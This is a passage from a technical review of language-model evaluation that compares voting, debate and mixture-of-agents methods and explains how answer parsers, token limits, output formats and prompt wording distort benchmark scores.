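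| Debate | The question; after round one, also the other agents' last responses | Vote after the last round | 3 agents × 3 rounds = 9 |
| Mixture-of-agents | The question; after layer one, also all responses from the layer before | One aggregator | 5 models × 3 layers + 1 = 16 |

In mixture-of-agents, five copies of a model might write solutions to the three-ball item, three ending in yellow and two in pink. Five copies in the next layer each read all five solutions and write a new one that combines them. A third layer does the same with the second layer's solutions, and an aggregator reads the last five and answers. Each layer's prompts include only the previous layer's solutions, so they stay about the same length. Agents in a debate usually keep earlier rounds in their prompts, so the prompts grow with every round.

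### When a vote helps

Suppose that a question has two options and a model picks the right one 60% of the time. Nine independent votes give the right answer if at least five of them are correct. With *p* = 0.6, the chance of that is

Σ C(9, *k*) *pᵏ*(1 − *p*)⁹⁻ᵏ for *k* from 5 to 9 = 73%.

If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives an accuracy of 27%. Voting favors whichever answer the model gives most often, so a model that is usually wrong will be wrong even more often with voting.

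With three or more options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes, and the result depends on how the wrong answers are spread. Take a model that is right 40% of the time on a three-option question. If it gives each wrong answer 30% of the time, nine votes raise its accuracy to 49%. If it gives one wrong answer 50% of the time and the other 10%, nine votes lower its accuracy to 37%. (Both figures assume that ties are broken at random.)

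Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, give a general condition under which voting helps: β > *c*/(1 + *c*), where β is the chance that an attempt is right and *c* is the share of wrong attempts that give the most common wrong answer. The threshold for β is 50% when all wrong attempts give the same answer and 33% when they split evenly between two.

Attempts also tend to fail together. If the errors of any two attempts have correlation ρ, then *n* attempts are equivalent to only *n*/(1 + ρ(*n* − 1)) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, nine attempts are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no number of attempts is equivalent to more than 2. Adding votes therefore brings diminishing returns even when the right answer is the most common one.

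A benchmark score doesn't show which questions voting would help with. A model that scores 60% may answer every question correctly 60% of the time, or it may answer 60% of the questions correctly every time and never the rest. Voting across several attempts would raise the score only in the first case.

The results from Michelman and colleagues fit this account. On FOLIO, where Gemini Pro's direct score was already below chance, a vote among ten agents lowered it from 21% to 16%. Some of the drop could come from decoding, since the single agent used greedy decoding and the ten agents sampled at temperature 0.7. In the other five combinations of model and test, voting changed the direct score by at most one percentage point. Voting added 4 to 8 points in all six combinations with zero-shot chain of thought, where single answers were much better.

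Giving each agent its own exemplars added little to this. Michelman and colleagues had expected a clear gain, but with random exemplars from the frozen bank, ten agents with separate exemplars scored between 5 points lower and 3 points higher than ten agents that shared them.

### A summarizer instead of a vote

Michelman and colleagues also compared the vote with their summarizer, which reasons step by step before it answers. With direct prompting, the ten candidate solutions are answers without reasoning, but the summarizer still beat the vote on object tracking, scoring 35% to the vote's 20% for Pro and 37% to 17% for Ultra.

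The likely reason is that the summarizer's call is the only one in that protocol where the model can write out the swaps. If so, the gain comes from chain of thought rather than collaboration, and the protocol is an inefficient way to get it. Ten direct answers and a summarizer take twelve calls, while a single agent with zero-shot chain of thought takes two and scored 49% and 78%.

When the agents wrote out their reasoning, the summarizer more often made results worse. In the few-shot columns, all ten agents shared the same random examples. All figures are percentages.

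| Test | Model | Zero-shot, vote | Zero-shot, summarizer | Few-shot, vote | Few-shot, summarizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | Pro | 51 | 45 | 55 | 40 |
| FOLIO | Ultra | 54 | 53 | 35 | 46 |
| Colored objects | Pro | 89 | 84 | 91 | 69 |
| Colored objects | Ultra | 84 | 82 | 71 | 76 |
| Object tracking | Pro | 57 | 59 | 69 | 41 |
| Object tracking | Ultra | 83 | 82 | 90 | 62 |

Michelman and colleagues write that with few-shot prompts, the summarizer helps the weaker model on FOLIO and colored objects. But their table shows those gains for Ultra, the larger model. Ultra's few-shot answers were worse than Pro's on both tests, so the summarizer may help when the candidate solutions are poor. Pro's 28-point loss on tracking doesn't fit that explanation well, because its vote scored only 69%.

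### Debate against nine independent attempts

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested whether debate adds anything beyond the benefit of extra attempts. They ran 23 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, on 100 questions from each of four tests: arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA (a five-option test of everyday knowledge). Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, and the control was a vote over nine independent responses from the same model. In another condition, each debater had a persona. The table gives average accuracy in percent after the researchers fixed an error that had left some debaters without room to answer.

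| Test | One agent | Nine votes | Debate | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 88.5 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 75.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 73.9 |

Debate scored 3.3 to 6.6 points higher than a single agent on the three tests with room for improvement. A vote among nine answers did about as well as debate on GSM8K and MMLU, and 2.3 points better on CommonsenseQA. Both methods generated nearly the same number of tokens, but the debating agents also read one another's responses, so debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long.

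A few weak models account for much of these averages. On GSM8K, Llama 3.2 3B scored 46% alone, 78% in debate and 85% with nine votes. It contributed more than two fifths of the average gain from debate on that test, while the median model gained only 1 point. On MMLU, the same model scored 17% alone, below the 25% expected from guessing, and 49% in debate. Many of its single responses probably contained no answer that the scoring program could read, and nine responses give the program more chances to find one.

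Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten teams that each combined three different models, average accuracy was 84.6% when the models answered once and voted, 87.2% after they had read one another's answers, and between 87.0% and 87.5% after each of the next three rounds. Answering a second time also doubled the number of responses, so the first rise isn't purely an effect of discussion.

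Mixing models did not give debate an advantage either. Across 80 three-model teams, debate scored 1.0 point less than a vote over nine responses from the same three models, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 1.6 points. But teams of three strong models gained 0.4 points from debating, and one type of five-agent team gained 2.8 points on MMLU.

### Personas

For the persona condition, Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 unusual characters, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, and gave each model the three that differed most in that model's internal representations. The personas lowered average accuracy from 84.4% in plain debate to 81.9%, still above the 80.4% of a single agent.

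The drop in accuracy came from giving the agents personas at all, not from the differences between those personas. To test whether very different characters struggle to follow one another's arguments, the researchers built eleven teams for each model, ranging from three nearly identical personas to three very different ones. The nearly identical personas lowered accuracy the most compared with plain debate, by 4.3 points on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy stayed level or rose slightly as the personas became more varied. Stronger models lost less accuracy than weaker ones.

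Ferreira and colleagues chose these models, all small by current standards, because the best models have too little room for improvement on such tests. Llama 4 Scout, the largest in the set, scored 87% on MMLU with varied personas and 83% with nine votes. With only 100 questions, this difference is weak evidence that larger models may make better use of personas.

None of the four tests involves tracking objects, and Ferreira and colleagues did not try BIG-Bench Hard, so it is uncertain whether their results hold for tasks like the three-ball item.

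### A study in which debate came out ahead

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached the opposite conclusion. They ran Llama 3.1 70B, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and tried 34 configurations that used up to about 20 times the compute of one chain of thought. The best result for each method was:

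| Method | Best configuration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 1 response | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency | 10 responses | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 models, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Debate and mixture-of-agents beat self-consistency by 1.3 and 2.7 points, respectively. The best mixture used 16 responses and self-consistency used 10, but self-consistency had stopped improving at about 10. Debate did best with two rounds, which is consistent with Ferreira and colleagues' finding about the first exchange.

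Each score has a 95% interval of about 3 points either way. Because the methods answered the same questions, whether a lead is significant depends on how often only one of the two methods compared is right. The 2.7-point lead would be significant if that happened on fewer than about 19% of the questions, which is plausible. The 1.3-point lead would be significant only if it happened on fewer than about 4%, which is unlikely for methods that rely on random sampling. Neither lead would be significant if the scores were independent, since the difference would then need to reach about 4 points.

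The comparison also uses each method's highest score. Debate and mixture-of-agents have more chances of a lucky result because they have two settings to vary, while self-consistency has one. Wunderlich and colleagues reply that the pattern recurs in neighbouring configurations, in checks on BIG-Bench Hard and with the 8B version of the model. This consistency is better evidence for mixture-of-agents than the 2.7 points alone, but the case for debate is weaker.

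### What counts as equal cost

The studies disagree partly because they hold different things equal.

| | Ferreira and colleagues | Wunderlich and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 23 open models, most under 40B | Llama 3.1, 70B and 8B | Five open models |
| Measure of cost | Number of responses | Estimated computing time | Tokens each agent may read and write |
| Debate against self-consistency | Ties or loses | 1.3 points ahead | Ties or loses in 93% of 980 settings |

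Debate looks efficient when measured by estimated computing time. A GPU can process all the tokens of a prompt together, but it must load the model's weights again for each token it generates. Reading other agents' responses therefore adds little time, even when it triples the number of tokens. Someone who pays for every token read would see a larger difference in cost.

Nguyen and colleagues give each agent a fixed window of tokens for everything it reads and writes, so every token of another agent's response leaves one fewer for its own reasoning. Self-consistency's lead over debate was largest when the window was small and almost disappeared when it was large. Debate was significantly ahead in only 0.5% of the settings. They point out that Wunderlich and colleagues gave each agent its own context, which avoids this trade-off.

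The studies also extracted answers differently. Ferreira and colleagues took the last answer stated in each response and then counted votes. Wunderlich and colleagues ended every method by asking for the final choice and took the option to which the model gave the highest probability. Their procedure always yields an answer, so voting cannot raise accuracy by outnumbering responses with no readable answer, as it may have done for Llama 3.2 3B.

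*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) also gives a theoretical argument for a single agent. It treats the messages between agents as a function of the full context, which one agent could have seen. Processing information cannot add to what it reveals about the right answer, so an ideal reader of the full context does at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. Real models are not ideal readers, and a summary may help them find something they would otherwise miss, so the argument can't settle whether a given debate will beat a given single agent.

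### Right answers that debate destroys

Debate can lead agents to change right answers to wrong ones, as well as to correct wrong ones. Counting each agent's answer to each question as one case, Ferreira and colleagues found that debate corrected a wrong answer in 7.6% of cases and changed a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. Debate therefore improved accuracy overall, but voting over independent responses did at least as well.

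Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found a much worse case. They tested three small models, running teams of ten copies of each for three rounds. They compared debate with self-correction, in which each agent revises its answer without seeing the others' answers and the team then votes. On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and stranger numbers, Ministral-3-8B agents abandoned 70.0% of their right answers after reading their peers' responses and corrected only 10.7% of their wrong ones. The team scored 20.7% with debate and 48.3% with self-correction, while one agent answering once scored 24.7%.

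A limit on response length, rather than persuasion, may explain part of the 70%. Agents could write at most 350 tokens per turn on GSM-Hard. If the published token counts cover only the final round, as the table's heading suggests, Ministral's responses averaged 338 tokens in debate and 253 in self-correction. Many debaters would then have reached the limit before stating an answer.

The other results were less extreme. In debate on the same test, Qwen2.5-7B lost 6.9% of its right answers and corrected 18.8% of its wrong ones. Its team scored 58.8%, however, compared with 61.0% for self-correction. The team scored 63.2% when its agents read solutions to unrelated problems. Across all models and tests, debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction and was never more accurate by a statistically significant margin.

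Bertalanič and Fortuna also count how often at least one of the ten agents had the right answer, and treat the gap between that figure and the team's score as knowledge the team discarded. This makes some sense for GSM-Hard, where guessing a number rarely works, but little sense for the four-option questions in their other test. At least one of Ministral's agents had the right answer on 81.0% of those questions, but ten random guesses would include it 94% of the time.

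In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) limited each method to 960 generated tokens per question. On 300 questions that require combining several facts, debate between two Llama 3.1 8B agents correctly answered 47 that a three-way vote had got wrong, and missed 37 that the vote had got right. In 17 of those 47 cases, all three votes had agreed on the wrong answer, so debate can sometimes fix errors that can't be detected from disagreement among the votes. Hu and colleagues put this share at 66%, but their table gives that figure only if two-to-one votes are also counted.

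The balance of gains and losses was clearer when all three votes differed, with debate correcting 16 answers and spoiling 2. Ministral showed the same pattern more weakly, and overall debate spoiled more of its answers than it corrected.

Long debates also make agents' answers less independent. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) estimates that three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflecting on their own answers. A unanimous answer after a long debate is therefore hardly better evidence than one agent's answer, and debate made unanimous wrong answers more common.

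*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares theoretical models of both outcomes. In one, similar agents treat each other's answers as evidence, and the expected share of right answers stays the same from round to round while agreement changes. In the other, discussion can be more accurate than the initial vote under certain conditions. The near balance that Hu and colleagues found for Llama is close to the first model, while the surplus of corrections in Ferreira and colleagues' data suggests that agents sometimes recognise a better answer.

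Using several agents may help less when a model has built-in reasoning. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, tested a 7B model called Pangu. With its thinking mode off, a debate between two opposed agents and a judge lowered its GSM-Hard score by 13.3 points, while reviewing and revising its own solution raised the score by 6.1. When they tried one multi-agent method on each of three tests with thinking on, the changes ranged from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 1.5.

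### Separating extra attempts from discussion

A multi-agent gain splits into two parts when a study includes a vote at similar cost. One part is the vote's gain over a single attempt, and the other is the multi-agent method's gain over the vote. In points, the results above divide as follows:

| Method and test | Total gain | From attempts and a vote | From reading other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
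| Debate, GSM8K | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Debate, MMLU | 6.6 | 6.9 | −0.3 |
| Debate, CommonsenseQA | 5.7 | 8.0 | −2.3 |
| Debate, MMLU-Pro | 5.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Mixture-of-agents, MMLU-Pro | 7.1 | 4.4 | 2.7 |

Voting over several attempts uses more compute, but the gain is still informative about the model. A vote succeeds only where the right answer is already the model's most common one, so the voted score estimates how often that happens, which a single attempt can understate. However, the model does not change between the first attempt and the ninth, and a competing model given only one attempt might gain just as much from nine.

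A gain from reading other answers could show that a model can also recognise and use a better solution. The evidence for this ability in these models is thin, since the gain is small or negative everywhere except in mixture-of-agents. Another experiment by Wunderlich and colleagues suggests the ability is fragile. Llama 3.1 70B scored 52.9% when it aggregated solutions written by the 8B version, compared with 64.3% when it worked alone with one chain of thought.

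Extra compute also did not bring the 8B model up to the 70B model's accuracy. No configuration of the 8B model reached 53% on MMLU-Pro, although the most elaborate ones used more compute than a single response from the 70B model.

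## Answer formats and scoring errors that look like missing ability

A model can work out the right answer and get no credit for it. The response must be complete, and the scoring software must then find the final answer, convert it to a standard form and compare it with the reference. A failure at any of these steps can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

*Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) separates five outcomes, which an ordinary accuracy score merges into two:

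| How the response ended | What the software found |
|---|---|
| At the token limit | No readable answer |
| At the token limit | A readable answer |
| By itself | No readable answer |
| By itself | A wrong answer |
| By itself | The right answer |

Only the fourth outcome counts clearly against the model's ability. A refusal usually lands in the third.

### The object-tracking parser

A parser is the part of the scoring software that picks out the answer from a model's response. Michelman and colleagues describe theirs in an appendix. For object tracking, it converts the response to lower case, strips the punctuation, and deletes "the", "has", "ball", "present", "is playing", "is dancing with", and phrases like "at the end of the game". Ideally, this leaves only the object.

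In the three-ball item, Bob ends up with the yellow ball, so the parsed reference answer is "yellow". If the software then requires an exact match, these responses get the following marks:

| Response | After parsing | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow. | yellow | 1 |
| The yellow ball. | yellow | 1 |
| Bob has the yellow ball. | bob yellow | 0 |
| Yellow, not pink. | yellow not pink | 0 |
| Solution 3. | solution 3 | 0 |

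The third response is correct but scores zero because the scorer doesn't delete people's names. The last response could come from a summarizer, which reads candidate solutions numbered in this way. Michelman and colleagues suggest that the summarizer did badly on tracking with few-shot prompts because its task is less like completing a text. Their explanation is consistent with the summarizer losing points because of its answer format.

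The software also counts votes after parsing. Suppose six of ten runs conclude yellow and four conclude pink, but three of the six write "Bob has the yellow ball". The count is four for "pink", three for "yellow" and three for "bob yellow", so pink wins.

The other two parsers also misread some answers. The FOLIO parser takes the last word, so it extracts "turkey" from "True, because Tom is a wild turkey". The colored-objects parser looks for a numeral, then for a number word, and otherwise takes the first word. It extracts "the" from "The stress ball is blue", and "one" from "the blue one".

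Ultra's accuracy on colored objects may have fallen to 11% with fixed exemplars because the software couldn't read its answers. But those exemplars came from solutions the software had already marked correct, so their answers were readable, and models tend to copy the format of their exemplars.

The same parser can fail on one version of a model and work on another. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a pattern-matching parser found no answer in 97.6% of EuroLLM 1.7B's responses to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, compared with 0.0% for the 9B version. Sometimes the model's formatting causes the failure instead. According to *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026), most extraction failures on the MATH benchmark came from models that left out the required answer box.

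### Token limits and full context windows

Hou and colleagues separated the effect of a token limit from that of a parsing rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero with a limit of 16 tokens. With the same prompt and a limit of 512 tokens, it finished every response but still scored zero, because the parsing rule gave no credit to a response containing more than one whole number. When the researchers took the last number in each response as the answer, the same responses scored 60 out of 60.

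Hou and colleagues used the strict rule because they wanted to measure tracking without written steps, and Sonnet wrote out steps despite an instruction to reply with only the number. Its score of zero fairly reflects how it followed that instruction, but is not evidence that Sonnet cannot track the totals.

Many other failures in the same experiment were genuine. On lists of 100 updates, 329 of the 360 responses contained exactly one number, as the rule required, but 326 of those numbers were wrong, so changing the parser would not make those responses correct.

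Debate can also lose answers by filling a model's context window, the number of tokens it can handle at once, including both the prompt and the response. Each round lengthens the prompt, and reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens per turn. Ferreira and colleagues found that transcripts had nearly filled the windows of five models, which then returned empty answers that the software marked wrong. In Qwen3.5-27B's seven-agent debates on three of the tasks, 93% to 100% of final-round answers were empty.

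Most of debate's apparent weakness came from the affected runs. Across 276 paired comparisons, debate originally scored 1.84 points below self-consistency. Leaving out those runs cut the deficit to 0.30 points, and repeating them with 131,000-token windows cut it to 0.06. In one case, Qwen3.5-27B's score on GPQA rose from 24% to 82%.

Ferreira and colleagues also caught an error in the other direction. On their hardest questions, a cap on response length lowered the scores of the independent attempts, and this alone made debate appear to be ahead. To avoid overflow, their rule is that the context window must hold the number of agents times the number of rounds times the tokens allowed per turn. Three agents that write up to 10,000 tokens in each of three rounds need 90,000 tokens, more than the 16,000 to 32,000 that the five models originally had.

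### Formats that change the reasoning

A format rule can also make the answer itself worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this effect, compared free text with structured formats such as JSON, in which a program expects labelled fields. The study used another language model to extract answers from free text, so that a rigid parser would not distort the comparison.

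On a task that required joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in OpenAI's JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field every time. It therefore gave its answer before writing any reasoning, which turned a chain-of-thought prompt into a direct-answer prompt.

On object tracking, GPT-4o-mini averaged 82.9% in free text and 76.4% in JSON mode. This gap is weak evidence by itself because the scores varied widely between prompt wordings, with standard deviations of 5.7 and 9.7 points. The model scored 81.8% with a newer OpenAI feature that enforces a given set of fields.

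Tam and colleagues conclude that parsing errors were not the main cause of the accuracy losses. This holds for Llama 3 8B on the last-letter task, where the software failed to read only 0.15% of JSON responses but accuracy was 38 points lower than in free text. But Claude 3 Haiku's score on grade-school maths fell from 87.0% to 23.4% when the prompt specified the JSON fields, and the paper's error table lists 60% of its JSON responses on that test as unreadable. If both figures describe the same runs, parsing errors account for most of that drop. For most models, answering in free text and then converting the answer to the required format avoided nearly all of the loss.

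In a case from August 2026, changing the answer format reversed a conclusion. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models from three companies to reason in Greek. All 12 trained versions they compared had a deficit of 3.0 points on commonsense questions, which they attributed to forgetting. They withdrew that claim after asking 300 of the questions again with a prompt that allowed only a letter in reply, which turned the deficit into a lead of 1.7 points.

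The same letter-only prompt would have been a poor choice for their logic questions, where it lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. A model that must answer at once has little chance of solving logic problems that need several steps.

A lead of 1.7 points on 300 questions is about five questions, so it is no evidence that the Greek training helped. The letter-only prompt simplified the scoring, but it also stopped the models from reasoning at length. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that the models never lost the ability. A more cautious reading is that the deficit appears only in long answers, which would still matter to anyone who uses the models for long answers.

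Their scoring software had other faults. One version treated the last option mentioned in a response as its answer, so it misread any response that gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong. On one set of questions, this created a false lead of 29.8 points for the trained model, which wrote less. The software also read numbers in the English style. Greek uses a full stop to separate thousands, so a correct answer of 114.200 became 114.2 and scored zero. That error affected only 5 of 1,100 maths answers, but tests written in English would never have revealed it.

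### Counting unreadable responses

Evaluators have to decide what to do with a response that contains no readable answer. If a share *r* of all responses is readably right and a share *u* is unreadable, accuracy is

- *r* when unreadable responses count as wrong,
- *r*/(1 − *u*) when the evaluator leaves them out,
- at most *r* + *u*, if every unreadable response was in fact right.

With *r* at 50% and *u* at 20%, these figures are 50%, 62.5% and 70%. The middle figure is biased toward models that refuse or run out of tokens mainly on hard questions, because it leaves those questions out.

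Studies differ in how they score responses without a readable answer. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes refusals and empty replies, which hardly affects its results because only 71 of 102,048 responses had no valid answer. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of models writing in a compressed style, counts unreadable responses as wrong. In 45 of its 80 combinations of model, test and condition, the parser could read less than 95% of the ordinary, uncompressed responses. For one small Gemma model, shorter answers raised the readable share from 49% to 88%, so compression seemed to improve its accuracy. The paper does not report gains where the readable share started below 95%.

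The way an evaluator scores unreadable answers can also distort comparisons between groups of questions. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) tested models on science and maths questions with images in six Indian languages. Aya-Vision-8B's drop from its English score was 13.2 points larger in the Dravidian languages than in the Indo-Aryan ones, but about two thirds of that gap depends on how unreadable answers are scored.

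### Wording or scoring

Researchers disagree about how much prompt changes that preserve meaning affect models' performance. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only formatting, such as capitalization, spacing and option numbering. They tested ten random formats on each of 53 tasks, using Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models. The gap between the best and worst formats had a median of 7.5 points and a maximum of 76.

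The median gap between the best and worst formats is less striking than the largest, which was 76 points. If ten formats were equally good and their errors independent, chance alone would put about 5 points between the best and the worst on 1,000 questions at 50% accuracy. Chance cannot explain a 76-point gap, and neither can unreadable answers, because Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities of the valid options, which always yields an answer.

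Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring, including scoring by option probabilities, exaggerates models' sensitivity to prompt wording. They ran seven models on six tests with 12 paraphrased prompt templates. Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates when scored by option probabilities, but only 0.5 points when another language model judged its written answers. The rankings of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, where ordinary software could already recognise equivalent expressions, rankings were equally stable under both scoring methods.

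The ARC-Challenge comparison changes both how the model answers and how the answer is scored. Option probabilities are measured before the model writes anything, whereas the judge reads its written answer. Some of the stability may therefore come from letting the model answer in its own way, with room to explain, and not just from more tolerant scoring.

A model's average score can also stay stable across templates while its results on individual questions change. Human raters checked answers to 50 questions per test under all 12 templates. Gemma 2 got the same mark under every template on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of the harder GPQA Diamond questions.

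Later evidence partly supports each side. Ku's LSAT results support Hua and colleagues on strong reasoning models. For both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, scores under any two prompts were statistically equivalent to within 2 points. Ku could not establish the same for the small models because their scores varied too much.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found a large prompt effect and a large scoring error. They tested models with 1 to 8 billion parameters under five prompt variants, with 500 questions per combination. Moving the instruction away from the input lowered the accuracy of all five of their main models by 6 to 47 points on two short-text classification tests. On two reasoning tests, it changed accuracy by about 6 points at most.

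Some of that loss may come from responses that contain no label. On one test, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative, Mistral 7B scored 43.4%, below the about 50% expected from guessing. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that a model may continue a short text when the instruction is not next to it, though they did not test this.

The scoring error affected chain-of-thought prompting. On ARC-Challenge, the five models averaged 79.6% under the other four prompts but 14.2% when asked to reason step by step, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The scorer had accepted an answer only if the response or its last line began with the right letter. Searching the same responses for phrases like "the correct answer is B" raised the average to 75.5%, and having each model add a single letter after its reasoning raised it to 80.8%. Written reasoning therefore had little effect on these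 models' accuracy.

Wording and scoring can also interact. In one of Hou and colleagues' comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 0 of 30 questions correctly with the original wording and 27 with a casual one. All 30 responses to the original wording hit the token limit, compared with 3 for the casual wording. The wording mainly affected whether Sonnet explained itself before answering.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, give a mathematical reason to expect some sensitivity to the prompt. They derive an upper bound on how far a model's next-token log probabilities can differ between two prompts with the same meaning, and find that the bound is high. They also find that templates usually affect the model's raw output scores more than the questions do. The high bound allows large changes but doesn't show that they happen, and a change in probability affects accuracy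 only if it changes the answer.

On balance, Hua and colleagues' argument applies when capable models write out their answers and the scorer accepts varied wording. Sclar and colleagues' warning still applies to small models and to scores based on option probabilities.

### Ability and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish an ability from performance on a task meant to measure it. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Hu and Frank (2024) apply this distinction to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They use "task demand" to mean a challenge unrelated to the ability that the task is meant to measure.

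One study compared pairs of tests that target the same ability but differ in how demanding they are. The more demanding grammar test asked a model which of two sentences was more correct, while the less demanding one checked whether the model gave "Rachelle had bought that chair" a higher probability than "Rachelle had bought that chairs". For reasoning problems, the more demanding test had the model write an answer, and the less demanding one compared the probabilities it gave to set answers. Models did worse on the more demanding versions, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training.

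Guessing could produce part of this pattern in the reasoning tests. A model with no ability would choose correctly between two given answers about half the time but would almost never write the correct answer on its own, so weak models would show a large gap between the two formats from guessing alone. The grammar tests avoid this problem because both versions have two options.

A good reply to the claim that format failures hide ability is that following a format is part of the task. Karmakar and Chatterjee point out that a deployed model has to produce output that other software can read. If a program needs a letter and gets a paragraph, the user isn't helped by the paragraph being correct.

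This is a reason to count format failures when the evaluator uses the same parser and instructions as the product, but a weak reason to treat them as failures of reasoning, because developers can often fix the format separately. For example, further training cut the share of responses without the requested answer line from 24% to 2.5% in one of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's models.

Another of their models, based on OpenAI's GPT-OSS, omitted that line from 35% of its maths responses. It scored 74.6% in maths, about 16 points below the original model. Accuracy was 92.2% among the responses that included the line, but this may overstate the model's ability if it tended to omit the line on harder questions.

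## One prompt for all models or the best prompt for each

One fair way to compare two models is to give both the same prompt *p* and compare A(*m₁*, *p*) with A(*m₂*, *p*). Another is to put equal effort into finding a good prompt for each model and compare the highest accuracy each reaches over the same set P. The two methods can rank the models differently. In Michelman and colleagues' experiment, Ultra led on colored objects with a direct prompt, but Pro led when each model used its best protocol.

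### The case for a shared prompt

If every model gets the same prompt, no model can score higher because someone wrote it a better one. Models were hard to compare without such a standard. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced Stanford's HELM benchmark suite, reports that the average model previously had results on only 17.9% of the suite's core tasks, and that some major models had no test in common. HELM tested 30 models from 12 organizations with the same five-exemplar prompts.

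HELM deliberately used plain prompts, arguing that a model should respond well to direct natural language without needing "model-specific incantations". On this view, needing a special prompt is a weakness that the score should reflect. A shared plain prompt therefore helps show which model does better for someone who asks in an ordinary way and doesn't adapt the wording to the model, which matters to many users.

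Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, measured what can go wrong when models are compared without a shared prompt. They used 16 versions of each prompt, combining four wordings with four orders of the answer options. They then compared each model with itself, with half of the versions on each side. A standard analysis that pooled prompts with and without exemplars falsely declared a winner in 18.7% of these comparisons.

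There is also a practical argument for giving every model the same prompt. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe a public collection of more than 70 evaluations. They use no elicitation methods, for consistency, because trying every method on every model would be impractical. They acknowledge that a plain prompt may suit some models better than others.

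That concession matters because a shared prompt can favor some models over others. Li and Ni compared 15 small open models, none larger than 7 billion parameters, with no exemplars and with two. Of 270 pairs of models across four tests, 221 had the same clear winner in both conditions and 16 clearly reversed. Fifteen of the 16 reversals involved one model, Llama 3.2 3B. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 88.5% to 67.7% when the two exemplars were in the same message as the question being tested. Most of the loss disappeared when Li and Ni supplied the same exemplars as earlier turns of a chat, so the two-exemplar comparison had mainly measured how well Llama handled one prompt layout.

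A mistake in a shared protocol can also affect every model's score. Manik and Wang deliberately used one minimal set of prompts for their seven models. They found that their prepared version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, listed the correct answer as option A in all 500 questions, which would have raised the score of any model that tended to choose A. After they shuffled the options, always answering A scored 23.8%.

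### The case for each model's best prompt

Companies that build a product on a language model usually adjust the prompt until it works well, so accuracy under somebody else's prompt matters little to them. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Optimization before Evaluation*, drawing on experience at SAP, a business software company. They call a comparison under one fixed prompt "model-centric" and one under tuned prompts "application-centric". A team that plans to tune its prompt anyway can use the application-centric comparison to choose a model.

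Sadjoli and colleagues tuned the instructions for five models from 2024 on eight tasks, five of them from SAP's business. They compared the models' rankings before and after tuning with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau averaged 0.23, so only about six in ten pairs of models kept their order. On GSM8K, an open model with 8 billion parameters replaced a closed commercial model in first place.

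These results probably exaggerate how much tuning matters. Five models make only ten pairs, so tau can change a lot when two models with nearly equal scores swap places. Sadjoli and colleagues also ran each search only once and included no reasoning models.

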